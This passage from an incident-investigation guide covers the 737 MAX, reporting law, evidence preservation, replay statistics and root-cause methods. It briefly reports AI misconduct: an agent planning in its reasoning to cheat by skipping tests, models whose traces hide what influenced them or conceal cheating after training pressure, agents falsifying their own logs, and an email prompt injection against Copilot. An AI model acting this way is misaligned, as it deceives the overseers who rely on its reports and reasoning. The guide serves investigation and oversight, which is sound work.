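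Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the Lion Air crash, which brought the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

### Where the estimate went wrong

The FAA assumed that only one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly when MCAS malfunctioned. A rough reconstruction from the published totals, using the House committee's 30-year period, shows the effect of that assumption. If one malfunction in a hundred caused a crash, 15 crashes would imply about 1,500 malfunctions. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years over that period, so there would be one malfunction in every 96 aircraft-years. Each crash would kill about 193 people, including some on the ground.

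The immediate question was how much harm malfunctions could cause in the eight months before the expected correction. In that time, a fleet of 387 aircraft would fly for 258 aircraft-years and have about 2.7 malfunctions. The table shows how the expected harm changes with the share of crews that fail to respond correctly.

| Share of crews that fail | Expected crashes in eight months | Expected deaths |
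|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.03 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.27 | 52 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.3 | 260 |

According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 could react successfully within 10 seconds. On that assumption, another crash before the correction looked unlikely, at about one chance in 37. If half of all crews failed, the FAA should have expected at least one more. The decision therefore depended on an assumption about human behaviour that had little support. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to the same malfunction in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but told the House committee that it could find no record of having informed the FAA.

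The FAA did not have the simulator test result, but it knew that a crew had just failed to recover and that the pilots had to work out what was happening amid several alarms. One simulator test and one crash are too little evidence for a precise failure rate, but they suggest that one in a hundred was optimistic.

On 17 December, two weeks after the estimate, Boeing told the FAA that its analysis of possible failures had not considered what would happen if a single sensor gave wrong data. Boeing had also not repeated that analysis after changing MCAS during flight tests. It argued that neither omission broke any rule, and the FAA reached the same conclusion early in 2019. But compliance did not show that the aircraft was safe to fly that winter, and the new information was a good reason to redo the estimate with worse assumptions.

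Withdrawing the aircraft would also have done much less harm than withdrawing an insulin pump. Grounding the fleet would have cost Boeing and the airlines a lot of money and disrupted many journeys, but most passengers could have taken another aircraft or travelled later. Even a moderate chance of a second crash was therefore a strong argument for grounding the fleet.

Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to the committee by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. That is true of every airliner, but when a safety case depends on people to make up for a software fault, the investigators need evidence that ordinary users can do it without warning and while other things are going wrong.

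### Who must report, and by when

Organisations often have to notify a regulator while they are still making the system safe, and they may also have to report the safety measure itself. The European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), covers the reporting of both serious incidents and "field safety corrective actions", such as a recall or an urgent software change.

The table below gives the main duties. The deadlines for the EU AI Act come from Sidhu and colleagues. The other rows describe the rules as they stood in mid-2025, so anyone filing a report should check the current text, especially for the American order on automated-driving crashes, which the road safety regulator issued for a limited period and has amended several times.

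| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device reporting (21 CFR Part 803) | Manufacturer | The device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or had a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public | FDA |
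| The same | Hospital or other facility using the device | The device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | 10 working days | FDA and manufacturer for a death; manufacturer for an injury, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer | A serious incident, including one that might have led to death or serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority |
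| Post-market rules for Great Britain, in force since June 2025 | Manufacturer | A serious incident, on much the same terms as in the EU | 15, 10 or 2 days, as in the EU | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not yet in practical effect) | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident in which harm happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority; the EU's AI Office for some systems |
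| US order on automated-driving crashes (Standing General Order 2021-01) | Manufacturers and operators that the order names | A crash soon after use of automated driving or advanced driver assistance, if for example someone died or went to hospital | 5 days; monthly for some less serious crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
| US aviation accident notification (49 CFR Part 830) | Aircraft operator | An accident, or a listed serious incident such as a flight-control failure | Immediately; a written report within 10 days of an accident | National Transportation Safety Board |

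The reporting period usually starts on the day the organisation learns of the event. A complaint left in a support inbox for three weeks can therefore use up most of that period before an engineer sees it.

The triggers differ most on near misses. The insulin pump's manufacturer would have to report the near miss from the first section under the American and European device rules, because the same malfunction could kill someone if it happened again. The AI Act would not require a report. The European Commission (2025) explains in its draft guidance that the Act defines only a "serious incident" and creates no duty to report lesser ones. A company that reports only what the Act requires would therefore not give regulators early warning of dangerous malfunctions through near-miss reports.

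### When Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies

The European Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules that decide which AI systems count as high-risk. Article 73 itself did not change, but only providers of high-risk systems have to report under it.

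Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives two later start dates for the reporting duty. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. On this reading, nobody has to file an Article 73 report yet.

Even then, the duty will not cover every system. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. An AI device that a private clinic buys in early 2028 might therefore stay outside Article 73 for years if its maker doesn't significantly change the design.

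Aircraft and road vehicles are largely outside this part of the Act, because the EU regulates their safety under separate laws. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group. A fatal crash caused by a car's driving software would therefore not lead to an Article 73 report.

Paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 73* limits AI Act reporting for high-risk AI medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Makers continue to report deaths and injuries under the device regulation. Suppose the sepsis model from the first section misses a case and the patient dies. The maker reports her death to the device authority. If investigators later find that the model scores patients from one ethnic group too low, the maker may also need to report discrimination under Article 73. The two reports could go to different authorities, and a team that thinks only about physical harm could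 easily overlook the discrimination report.

The amendments also created a separate reporting route for some AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of these systems will report to the AI Office, which will pass the information to the national authority. The route excludes medical devices and other products with their own safety laws.

### Reporting before the cause is known

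A hospital with one unexplained overdose may reasonably suspect a mistake by its own staff, but a regulator that receives similar reports from four hospitals has reason to suspect the device. The regulator can compare the cases only if the hospitals report them before finishing their own investigations. This is why the device rules require a report when a product "may have" contributed to harm. In the EU, a manufacturer must report on time even if it is unsure whether the event qualifies, but it can send an incomplete first report and add to it later.

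A first report should give the time of the failure, the software or model version, what happened to the person, and what the organisation has done to prevent another failure. If the report mentions a possible cause, it should say that the cause is only suspected. Later reports can correct it.

Companies may fear that reporting a failure will count as an admission of fault. Under the American device rules it does not, and a manufacturer may deny in the report itself that its device caused the harm. The European Commission has taken a similar position on the most powerful general-purpose AI models, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That position concerns a separate duty under Article 55 of the AI Act, so it may not apply to reports under Article 73. A report shows that someone had a reason to suspect the product, but establishing what the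 product did takes further work.

### Common mistakes

A plausible link between the software and the harm is enough to justify both a report and a protective measure, but some organisations wait for proof. At a hearing in December 2019, the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, said the agency had kept the 737 MAX flying after the Lion Air crash because it had not known the root cause. He later acknowledged in writing that after the crash the FAA had known about the faulty sensor and how MCAS had responded to it. The final report on the crash took a year, and a second 737 MAX crashed long before the report was ready.

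Blaming the user is another common mistake. In February 2019, Bahrami and other FAA officials briefed the committee's leaders on the Lion Air crash. They described it as a "one-off" and put most of the blame on the pilots. Less than a month later, a crew at another airline crashed in very similar circumstances. If several competent people make the same mistake with a system, its design has probably contributed. Calling a failure user error also doesn't remove the duty to report it. The American device rules list user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm, and the European rules include errors that result from how a device is designed to be used.

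People also assume that someone else has reported the failure. A nurse tells her manager, the manager expects the equipment department to contact the manufacturer, and the manufacturer assumes the hospital has told the regulator. ACCE warns that news of an incident often arrives late, third-hand and with few details, and advises equipment staff to assume that the rest of the response team still needs to be told. The same assumption is useful outside the hospital. One named person can list every organisation with a duty to report and mark each one as done only after seeing confirmation of its report.

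An AI supplier adds another link to this chain. The company that trained the sepsis model may not be the one that sells the finished device, and it may never hear about a patient's death unless the contract requires the seller to report it. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with most of their suppliers about information and technical access. A hospital or device maker buying such a model now can require incident notices in the contract before that rule applies.

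## Preserving the evidence and replaying the failure

Making a system safe can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A technician who restarts an infusion pump may clear the error codes in its memory, and a hospital that reverts to an earlier version of a model may overwrite the one that failed. Unless the delay would harm a patient, someone should copy the evidence before changing anything.

### Securing the device

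The Veterans Health Administration's incident guidebook, available on ACCE's website, tells hospital staff to start by photographing the device, its settings and everything attached to it, leaving the cables and controls as they are. They shouldn't switch it off, unplug it or take out the battery, because losing power may erase error codes. Moving a device usually means unplugging it, so they should copy the settings and logs first. They should also keep the tubing, electrodes and packaging, and hold off cleaning any of it.

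The device then goes into a locked store, away from the repair workshop. Everyone who takes it out or returns it signs a form, so the hospital can later show who had access. The manufacturer's engineers can be a great help, but under the guidebook they may go near the device only with a witness present.

A networked device needs extra care because its maker may update it overnight, or the device may overwrite its oldest log entries as new ones arrive. Pulling out the network cable prevents the update but also changes the device's state. It is usually better to copy the logs, note the software version and ask the maker to block updates to that unit.

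### Correcting the clocks

Before anyone removes the power, someone should compare each device's clock with a reliable reference and write down the difference, because hospital clocks are often wrong. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Julian Goldman of more than 1,700 clocks and 1,300 medical devices at four hospitals, which found inaccurate timekeeping throughout. RAPS, a professional society for specialists in medical regulation, reported an average error of more than 24 minutes in Goldman's research.

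Errors much smaller than that can reverse the order of events. Suppose the server that runs the sepsis model from the first section is 10 minutes fast, and the nurse's tablet is 3 minutes slow. The server logs the low risk score at 02:14, and the tablet logs the nurse opening the patient's page at 02:09. Going by those times, she made her decision before the score existed. In fact, the score appeared at 02:04 and she opened the page at 02:12, so she probably saw the score.

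The comparison should happen soon after the incident because clocks drift. Goodwin and colleagues cite a video camera and a hospital server whose clocks moved apart by about half a second an hour, or six minutes a month. Restarting a computer can introduce a new error. According to DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2024), part of the technical standard for medical images, a computer takes its first estimate of the time from a battery-powered clock, which is often 5 to 10 minutes out and occasionally hours or days.

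Handwritten times need the same treatment. Goodwin and colleagues cite a survey in which half the clinicians used a wall clock during emergencies and 46% used their own watch or other timepiece. An interviewer should therefore ask which clock the person looked at, and check that one too.

### Records to keep when an AI wrote the code

For AI-written code, most of the evidence is in the company's offices rather than at the bedside.

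| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The commit (the saved change in the version history) and the exact build on the device | Which lines changed, when, and whether the product in use contained them |
| The engineer's prompt, plus the files and standing instructions the assistant could read | Whether the model misread a good request or followed a bad one |
| The name and version of the model and of the coding tool around it | Where else the company may have similar mistakes |
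| The tests, their results, and who or what wrote them | Whether the tests were a separate check on the code |
| The record of pre-release review | Who read the code, for how long, and with what information |

The prompt can change the direction of an inquiry. Suppose an assistant wrote the insulin pump's faulty function, which stamps an old glucose reading with the current time. The engineer asked it to "make a reading available as soon as the sensor reconnects" and didn't mention the 15-minute limit. If the assistant could read the requirements document, it failed to apply the limit. If it couldn't, the company had set up the tool without the information it needed. The code is the same in both cases, but the company would have to correct different things.

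Who wrote the tests matters for a similar reason. If the same model also wrote the test for reconnection, the test might check that the reading has a current time stamp, and the faulty code would pass. An investigator who saw only that every test had passed would wrongly conclude that someone had checked this behaviour.

Version control systems keep commits indefinitely, but the prompt that produced the code may exist only in a chat history on the engineer's laptop, which the company wipes when she leaves. Saving the conversation with the commit takes little effort. Someone should first check it for passwords and patient data, since engineers sometimes paste in both.

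### Records to keep when an AI component was running

If the AI was part of the running system, investigators need to reconstruct one particular moment of its use.

| Evidence | What to capture |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The values as the model received them, including gaps and converted units |
| Outputs and confidence | The score or text, any confidence figure, and any alert that the system held back |
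| Model | The weights (the numbers that the model learned in training) if the organisation has them, or else the supplier's exact version identifier |
| Settings | Warning thresholds, the developer's standing instructions, and any settings that control randomness |
| Retrieved data | The documents, search results or database entries that the system fetched, as they were at the time |
| What the user saw | The screen itself, including wording, colour and position |
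| What the user did | Whether the user opened, dismissed or overrode the output, and what happened next |

Investigators can easily get the inputs wrong if they take them from the patient's record a week later. By then the laboratory may have corrected a result, or a nurse may have entered a temperature that she took before the model produced its score but typed in afterwards. A replay on those values would use different inputs from the original run, so the system has to save its inputs at the moment it uses them.

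Investigators need a separate record of what the screen showed, because the display can hide what the model calculated. If the sepsis warning appears at 20%, a patient with a score of 19% may get the same green "low risk" label as a patient with 2%. The log would show that the first patient's score was just below the threshold, but the nurse would have seen no sign of this on the screen.

As well as technical records, Sidhu and colleagues include organisational ones, such as changes to safeguards, operating procedures and approvals. For the sepsis model, these would show who chose the 20% threshold and whether anyone objected. They also recommend logs that reveal tampering. One way to build such a log is to give each entry a short code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. This protects an entry only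 after it is written. An AI agent can still write a false record of its own actions, so investigators need an independent record that the agent could not change.

### Why AI evidence disappears

Many organisations use a model hosted by its supplier, who can change it at any time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two such changes. On 25 April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. The next month, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log that recorded only "GPT-4o" or "Grok" would have looked the same before and after these changes.

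Suppliers also retire old models, and a customer may then be unable to run the version that failed. A device maker can avoid this by using a model whose weights it holds. Otherwise it can ask for a contract that guarantees access to each version for as long as the device is in use, though a small company may lack the bargaining power to get one.

AI suppliers also delete their logs after a time. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers an arrangement under which they normally stored nothing. A hospital may choose such an arrangement to protect its patients' privacy, but then its own log is the only one. American device rules also usually give manufacturers 30 days to file a report, so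 if a company waits until the deadline to contact its supplier, the data may already be gone. The company should send the supplier a written request to preserve the records on the first day.

Investigators also cannot count on regenerating a lost output. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies, and a number called a seed can make the random choices repeatable if the supplier allows it. Even with both fixed, a hosted model can give different answers to the same question, because the supplier's computers group requests differently from moment to moment, which causes small rounding differences that can change a word.

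### What developers should keep, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues propose a standard set of records for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. They separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer should keep in case investigators ask for it.

The incident report would give the exact version of the model and system, harmless technical details such as the temperature and seed, and a description of each tool the agent could use. It would include only part of the activity log, with sensitive material removed. The developer would keep the complete log, which covers the inputs and outputs of every component with times and identifiers. The developer would also keep a history of changes to the model and surrounding code, and a record of each tool's state before, during and after use. In serious cases, investigators could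 get supervised access to the system itself.

In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to determine which one is correct.

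The proposal depends on developers' goodwill wherever no law requires the records. Full logs are also a privacy risk. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered people's identities from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep everything for a limited period, extend it if an investigation needs more time, and set a longer period from the start for riskier uses. That seems reasonable for a hospital, as long as few people can open the logs and the system records each access.

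The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people recognise risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Because these requirements describe purposes rather than specific data, two companies could comply with very different logs.

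Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Both duties apply to high-risk systems, so they should start on the same dates as the Act's incident reporting, which is August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

Six months is short for some kinds of harm. If a model misses a small tumour on a scan in January and a doctor finds the cancer in November, a log kept for six months will be gone. A provider of such a system would find it hard to argue that six months suits the system's purpose. Hospitals and device makers should set the retention period by how long the harm can take to appear.

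### How many times to replay a failure

In a replay, investigators run the system again on the recorded inputs to see whether the failure recurs. They should use a copy, so that the original evidence stays intact, and disconnect anything that could act on the outside world. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the computer so badly that it no longer worked. Replaying that session on a live machine could repeat the damage. Investigators can instead give the agent recorded responses from its tools, but this works only as long as the agent takes the same steps as before, because there is no recorded response to a new action.

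One replay is enough if the system always produces the same output from the same input. With a language model, or any software whose behaviour depends on timing, the failure may occur only occasionally, and the rarer it is, the more runs are needed.

Suppose the failure occurs with probability *p* on each run. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see the failure at least once with confidence *c*, investigators need that second figure to be no more than 1 − *c*. Solving for *n* gives:

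n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is rounded up to a whole number. If a failure occurs once in 100 runs, 95% confidence requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, or 299 runs.

| Chance of failure on each run | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

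Investigators rarely know *p* in advance, so it is often more useful to calculate which failure rates a series of clean runs can rule out. A system that fails 26% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of producing ten clean runs. After 299 clean runs, a failure rate of 1% or more is unlikely, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 is still quite possible, because a system with that rate would get through 299 runs without a failure about three times in four. In a hospital whose model produces 2,000 scores a day, that rate would mean an average of two failures a day.

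The second Therac-25 bug, which skipped a safety check on every 256th run of a routine, shows how this applies to ordinary software. A tester who pressed "set" at random moments would need 766 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but one who knew about the counter could have found the bug in far fewer.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If investigators fix the seed and the system then produces the same output each time, 299 runs count as only one. They should vary the seed, or leave it unset as it probably was during the incident. A system that reuses saved answers can cause the same problem without anyone noticing.

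### What a clean replay leaves open

More runs cannot make up for the wrong conditions. In the formula, *p* is the chance of failure in the laboratory, which may be much lower than on the ward. The Therac-25 fault at Tyler appeared only when the operator corrected an entry quickly, so *p* was zero for an engineer who typed slowly, no matter how many times the engineer tried.

The Veterans Health Administration's guidebook describes a similar case with machines that warm or cool patients through a water-filled blanket. One type occasionally burned patients, yet it passed every inspection. Technicians tested it with a test probe, as the manufacturer recommended, while nurses used disposable temperature probes. The hospital stocked two brands of disposable probe that looked identical. One seemed to work in that machine but caused it to heat the blanket above the set temperature without showing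 an error. The guidebook insists on keeping the disposables because the inspections had left out the probe that caused the burns.

When a replay does not reproduce a failure, investigators can also come to distrust the people who reported it. In another of the guidebook's cases, intensive care staff said that a monitor sometimes swapped two blood pressure values, the mean and the diastolic. The hospital's engineers could not reproduce the swap and at first suspected that the staff were using the system wrongly, but later they saw it themselves. The manufacturer accepted that its product was at fault only after other hospitals confirmed the error, and it then found a software defect. After an unsuccessful replay, investigators should ask the witnesses again what the test left out, and ask other sites whether they have seen anything similar.

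If the log does not contain the full input, investigators have to replay the failure with each plausible input. Suppose the sepsis model's record is missing one laboratory value, which could plausibly have been any of 20 values. If the system's output varies randomly between runs, investigators need 299 runs per value for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs with the real input, or 5,980 runs in total. Two missing values with 20 possibilities each would take 119,600 runs. That may be easy for a small model, but it could be slow and expensive for a large one.

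Reproducing the failure through such a search is also weaker evidence. If the failure appears when the missing value is set to 3.1, the team has shown that the system can fail in that way, but not that the value was 3.1 on the night. Investigators would need other evidence for that, such as the laboratory's records. The report should state which inputs came from the log and which the team guessed.

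### A model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this trace can be very useful to investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents planned in its trace to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. Someone who saw only the result might have taken much longer to work out what had happened.

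But a trace can leave out what influenced the answer. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Newer models trained specifically to reason in writing have the same weakness. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The questions were also multiple choice, and the trace may reveal more on harder tasks where a model needs many written steps to reach the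 answer.

Training can make traces less reliable. Ezell and colleagues report OpenAI research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and strong pressure of this kind led models to hide the behaviour. A trace with no suspicious reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Investigators should ask the supplier whether it trained the model on the content of its traces. They should also ask whether they are reading the full trace, since some suppliers show customers only a summary.

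An explanation that an investigator asks for after the failure is even weaker evidence, because it is new text and may come from a different version of the model.

Investigators can treat either kind of account as a lead and test it by replay. Suppose an AI assistant leaves a blood thinner off a patient's discharge prescription, and the reason recorded in its trace is a recent bleed. The investigators replay the case 100 times with the note about the bleed and 100 times without it. If the assistant omits the drug 60 times with the note and 58 times without it, the bleed had little to do with the omission, and they should look for another cause. If the omissions fall from 60 to 2 without the note, the bleed did affect the result.

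## Working out the causes

A replay can show that a system is able to fail in a certain way. Investigators still have to explain why it failed on that occasion and why nothing prevented the harm. They begin by putting the events in order, then use one or more methods to work back to the conditions that led to them. The choice of method can change whom or what they hold responsible, as a crash in Arizona shows.

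On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

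### Building the timeline

After correcting the clocks, investigators usually start the timeline from an automatic log and add entries from video, phone records and interviews. Each entry needs a source and a note on whether the event was recorded or inferred. The table shows such a timeline for the Tempe crash, based on the NTSB's evidence.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | Source | Status |
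|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console | Video from inside the car | Recorded |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle | Driving system's log | Recorded |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object ("other") | Log | Recorded |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The system classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Log | Recorded |
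| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle | Log | Recorded |
| 1.5 | The system changed back to "other" and planned to steer around her | Log | Recorded |
| 1.2 | The system changed back to "bicycle", recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Log | Recorded |
| About 1 | The operator looked up | Video | Recorded |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Log | Recorded, but the slowing may not have begun |
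| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph | Log | Recorded |
| Last 6 seconds | The operator was watching television on her phone | Video and streaming records | Inferred |

The last entry is an inference because the phone was outside the camera's view. The streaming company's records show that a programme played throughout the trip, and the video shows where the operator looked. Together they are strong evidence, but a reader should be able to tell that no recording shows her watching the screen.

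When sources conflict, it helps to ask how each one could be wrong. The operator told the NTSB that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But video shows her placing a phone in the console before the trip, and the tablet's data show that she did not touch the tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB relied on the recordings. A good timeline includes the rejected account and the reason for rejecting it, in case new evidence turns up. It also leaves open whether the witness lied, since people can misremember a shocking event.

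Recordings can mislead as well. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the car's forward-facing video showed. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look unavoidable for any driver. In a police test, an officer in the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The test was easier than the real situation, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. The NTSB still had good reason to distrust the video, and it estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

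The timeline should also go back further than the last few minutes. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash, and a timeline that began when the car left the garage would miss that decision.

### Repeated "why" questions

Regulators often leave the choice of method open. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents without explaining how to do it. Many teams use repeated "why" questions, a method Toyota made popular. The team writes down what happened, asks why it happened, and then asks why again about each answer until it reaches something it can change, traditionally after about five questions.

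For the Tempe crash, the questions and answers might go like this:

1. Why did Herzberg die? The car hit her at 39 mph.
2. Why did the car hit her? The operator did not brake or steer in time.
3. Why not? She was looking down until about a second before impact.
4. Why was she looking down? She was watching television on her phone.
5. Why was she doing that at work? She ignored the company's ban on using phones.

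The evidence supports every answer, and the team could stop here, dismiss the operator and remind her colleagues of the ban. But if the team had answered the second question by saying that the driving system did not brake, the next questions would have led to Uber's engineers. A sixth question, about why nobody at Uber had noticed what the operator was doing, would have led to the managers. Whether a team asks these questions depends on its knowledge and curiosity, and sometimes on who attends the meeting.

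The method is good at linking an event to a nearby condition that someone can correct, but poor at finding causes that acted together, because each question gets one answer. A team can partly correct this by writing down every answer the evidence supports and following up each one.

### Fault trees

A fault tree shows how several events could combine to cause harm. Engineers usually draw one while designing a system, but investigators can use it to list possible causes and rule them out. They put the harmful event at the top and write beneath it the events that could directly cause it. An OR gate joins events if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must all happen. The investigators repeat this for each event until they reach basic ones, such as a broken sensor, then cross out the branches that the evidence contradicts.

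If the designers know how often the basic events happen, they can also calculate how likely the harm is. Suppose the insulin pump from the first section can give too much insulin either because it uses an old glucose reading or because its sensor reads too high. The first happens on 1 night in 1,000 and the second on 2 nights in 1,000 (these figures are invented). An OR gate joins the two, and the probabilities of rare events roughly add up, so the wearer gets too much insulin on about 3 nights in 1,000. The wearer comes to harm only if the low-glucose alarm also fails to bring help. If that happens one time in ten, the AND gate multiplies the probabilities to give 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003, or 3 nights in 10,000.

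That multiplication is valid only if the alarm fails independently of the pump's other problems, but the alarm uses the same sensor. When the sensor reads too high, the alarm stays silent, so nearly all of those 2 nights in 1,000 end in harm. With the old readings, the total is 0.002 + 0.0001 = 0.0021, or 21 nights in 10,000, which is seven times the first estimate. Looking for a part that appears on both sides of an AND gate is one of the most useful things an investigator can do with a fault tree.

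A fault tree covers only the events that somebody thought of. The 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 was a fault tree, and it left out programming errors. A simple tree also shows little about order or timing. It suits events that either happen or don't, so it is hard to use for gradual changes, such as a company paying less and less attention to safety.

### AcciMap

The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen developed AcciMap in the 1990s to include such organisational conditions. Investigators draw a chart with about six levels, from government at the top to equipment at the bottom. They put each contributing factor on the level where someone made the decision or the event took place. Then they draw arrows from each factor to whatever it made possible or more likely, and check the evidence for each arrow.

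The table shows what might appear on each level for the missed sepsis case from the first section. The factors are invented.

| Level | Possible factor |
|---|---|
| Government | Hospital funding leaves wards short of nurses at night |
| Regulators and professional bodies | No rule makes the supplier test the model on patients like those at this hospital |
| Hospital management | A committee raises the warning threshold to 20% to reduce false alarms |
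| Ward and technical management | A manager does not pass on nurses' complaints about missed cases |
| Events and people's actions | The nurse sees "low risk" and moves on to the next bed |
| Equipment and surroundings | The screen shows the same green label for a score of 19% as for 2% |

An empty level on the chart prompts the team to look for evidence there. The chart also helps the team direct recommendations to people who can act on them, since a ward manager, for example, can't change hospital funding. However, an arrow can stand for anything from a proven cause to a vague influence, so two teams with the same evidence may draw different charts. Evidence also tends to be thinner near the top, where it may be hard to show that a particular funding decision affected a particular patient.

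Aviation investigators often use a more standardised scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Ezell and colleagues list its four levels as organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Fixed categories make it easier to compare hundreds of accidents, though a team that uses only these four levels may overlook the role of regulators and government.

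### CAST

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the study of the Therac-25, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It treats an accident as a failure of control. In CAST, a controller can be a person or an organisation as well as an automatic system, and its job is to enforce safety constraints, which are limits that the system must stay within. An analysis has five main steps:

1. State the hazard and the safety constraint that should have prevented it.
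2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, what instructions they give and what information they get back.
3. For each controller, describe its responsibility, what it did or left undone, and why that seemed right at the time, given what it knew.
4. Look for problems that affected several controllers, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or a gradual loss of safeguards.
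5. Recommend changes to the control structure.

Investigators using CAST ask why an action seemed right to the person who took it, which leads them past operator error to the information, training and pressures behind the action. This makes CAST useful when every part of a system worked as designed and someone still came to harm. But it takes time and training, and investigators need people to speak frankly about their reasons. CAST also doesn't rank the findings, so a busy organisation may receive a long list with no indication of what to do first.

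### CAST and the Tempe crash

The NTSB's evidence covers most of what a CAST analysis needs, although the NTSB did not use CAST itself. The safety constraint is that a test car must not hit anyone in the road, including people who cross where they should not. At least five controllers could have helped enforce it.

The driving system detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Even when it classified someone as a pedestrian, it was not designed to allow for them crossing away from a marked crossing.

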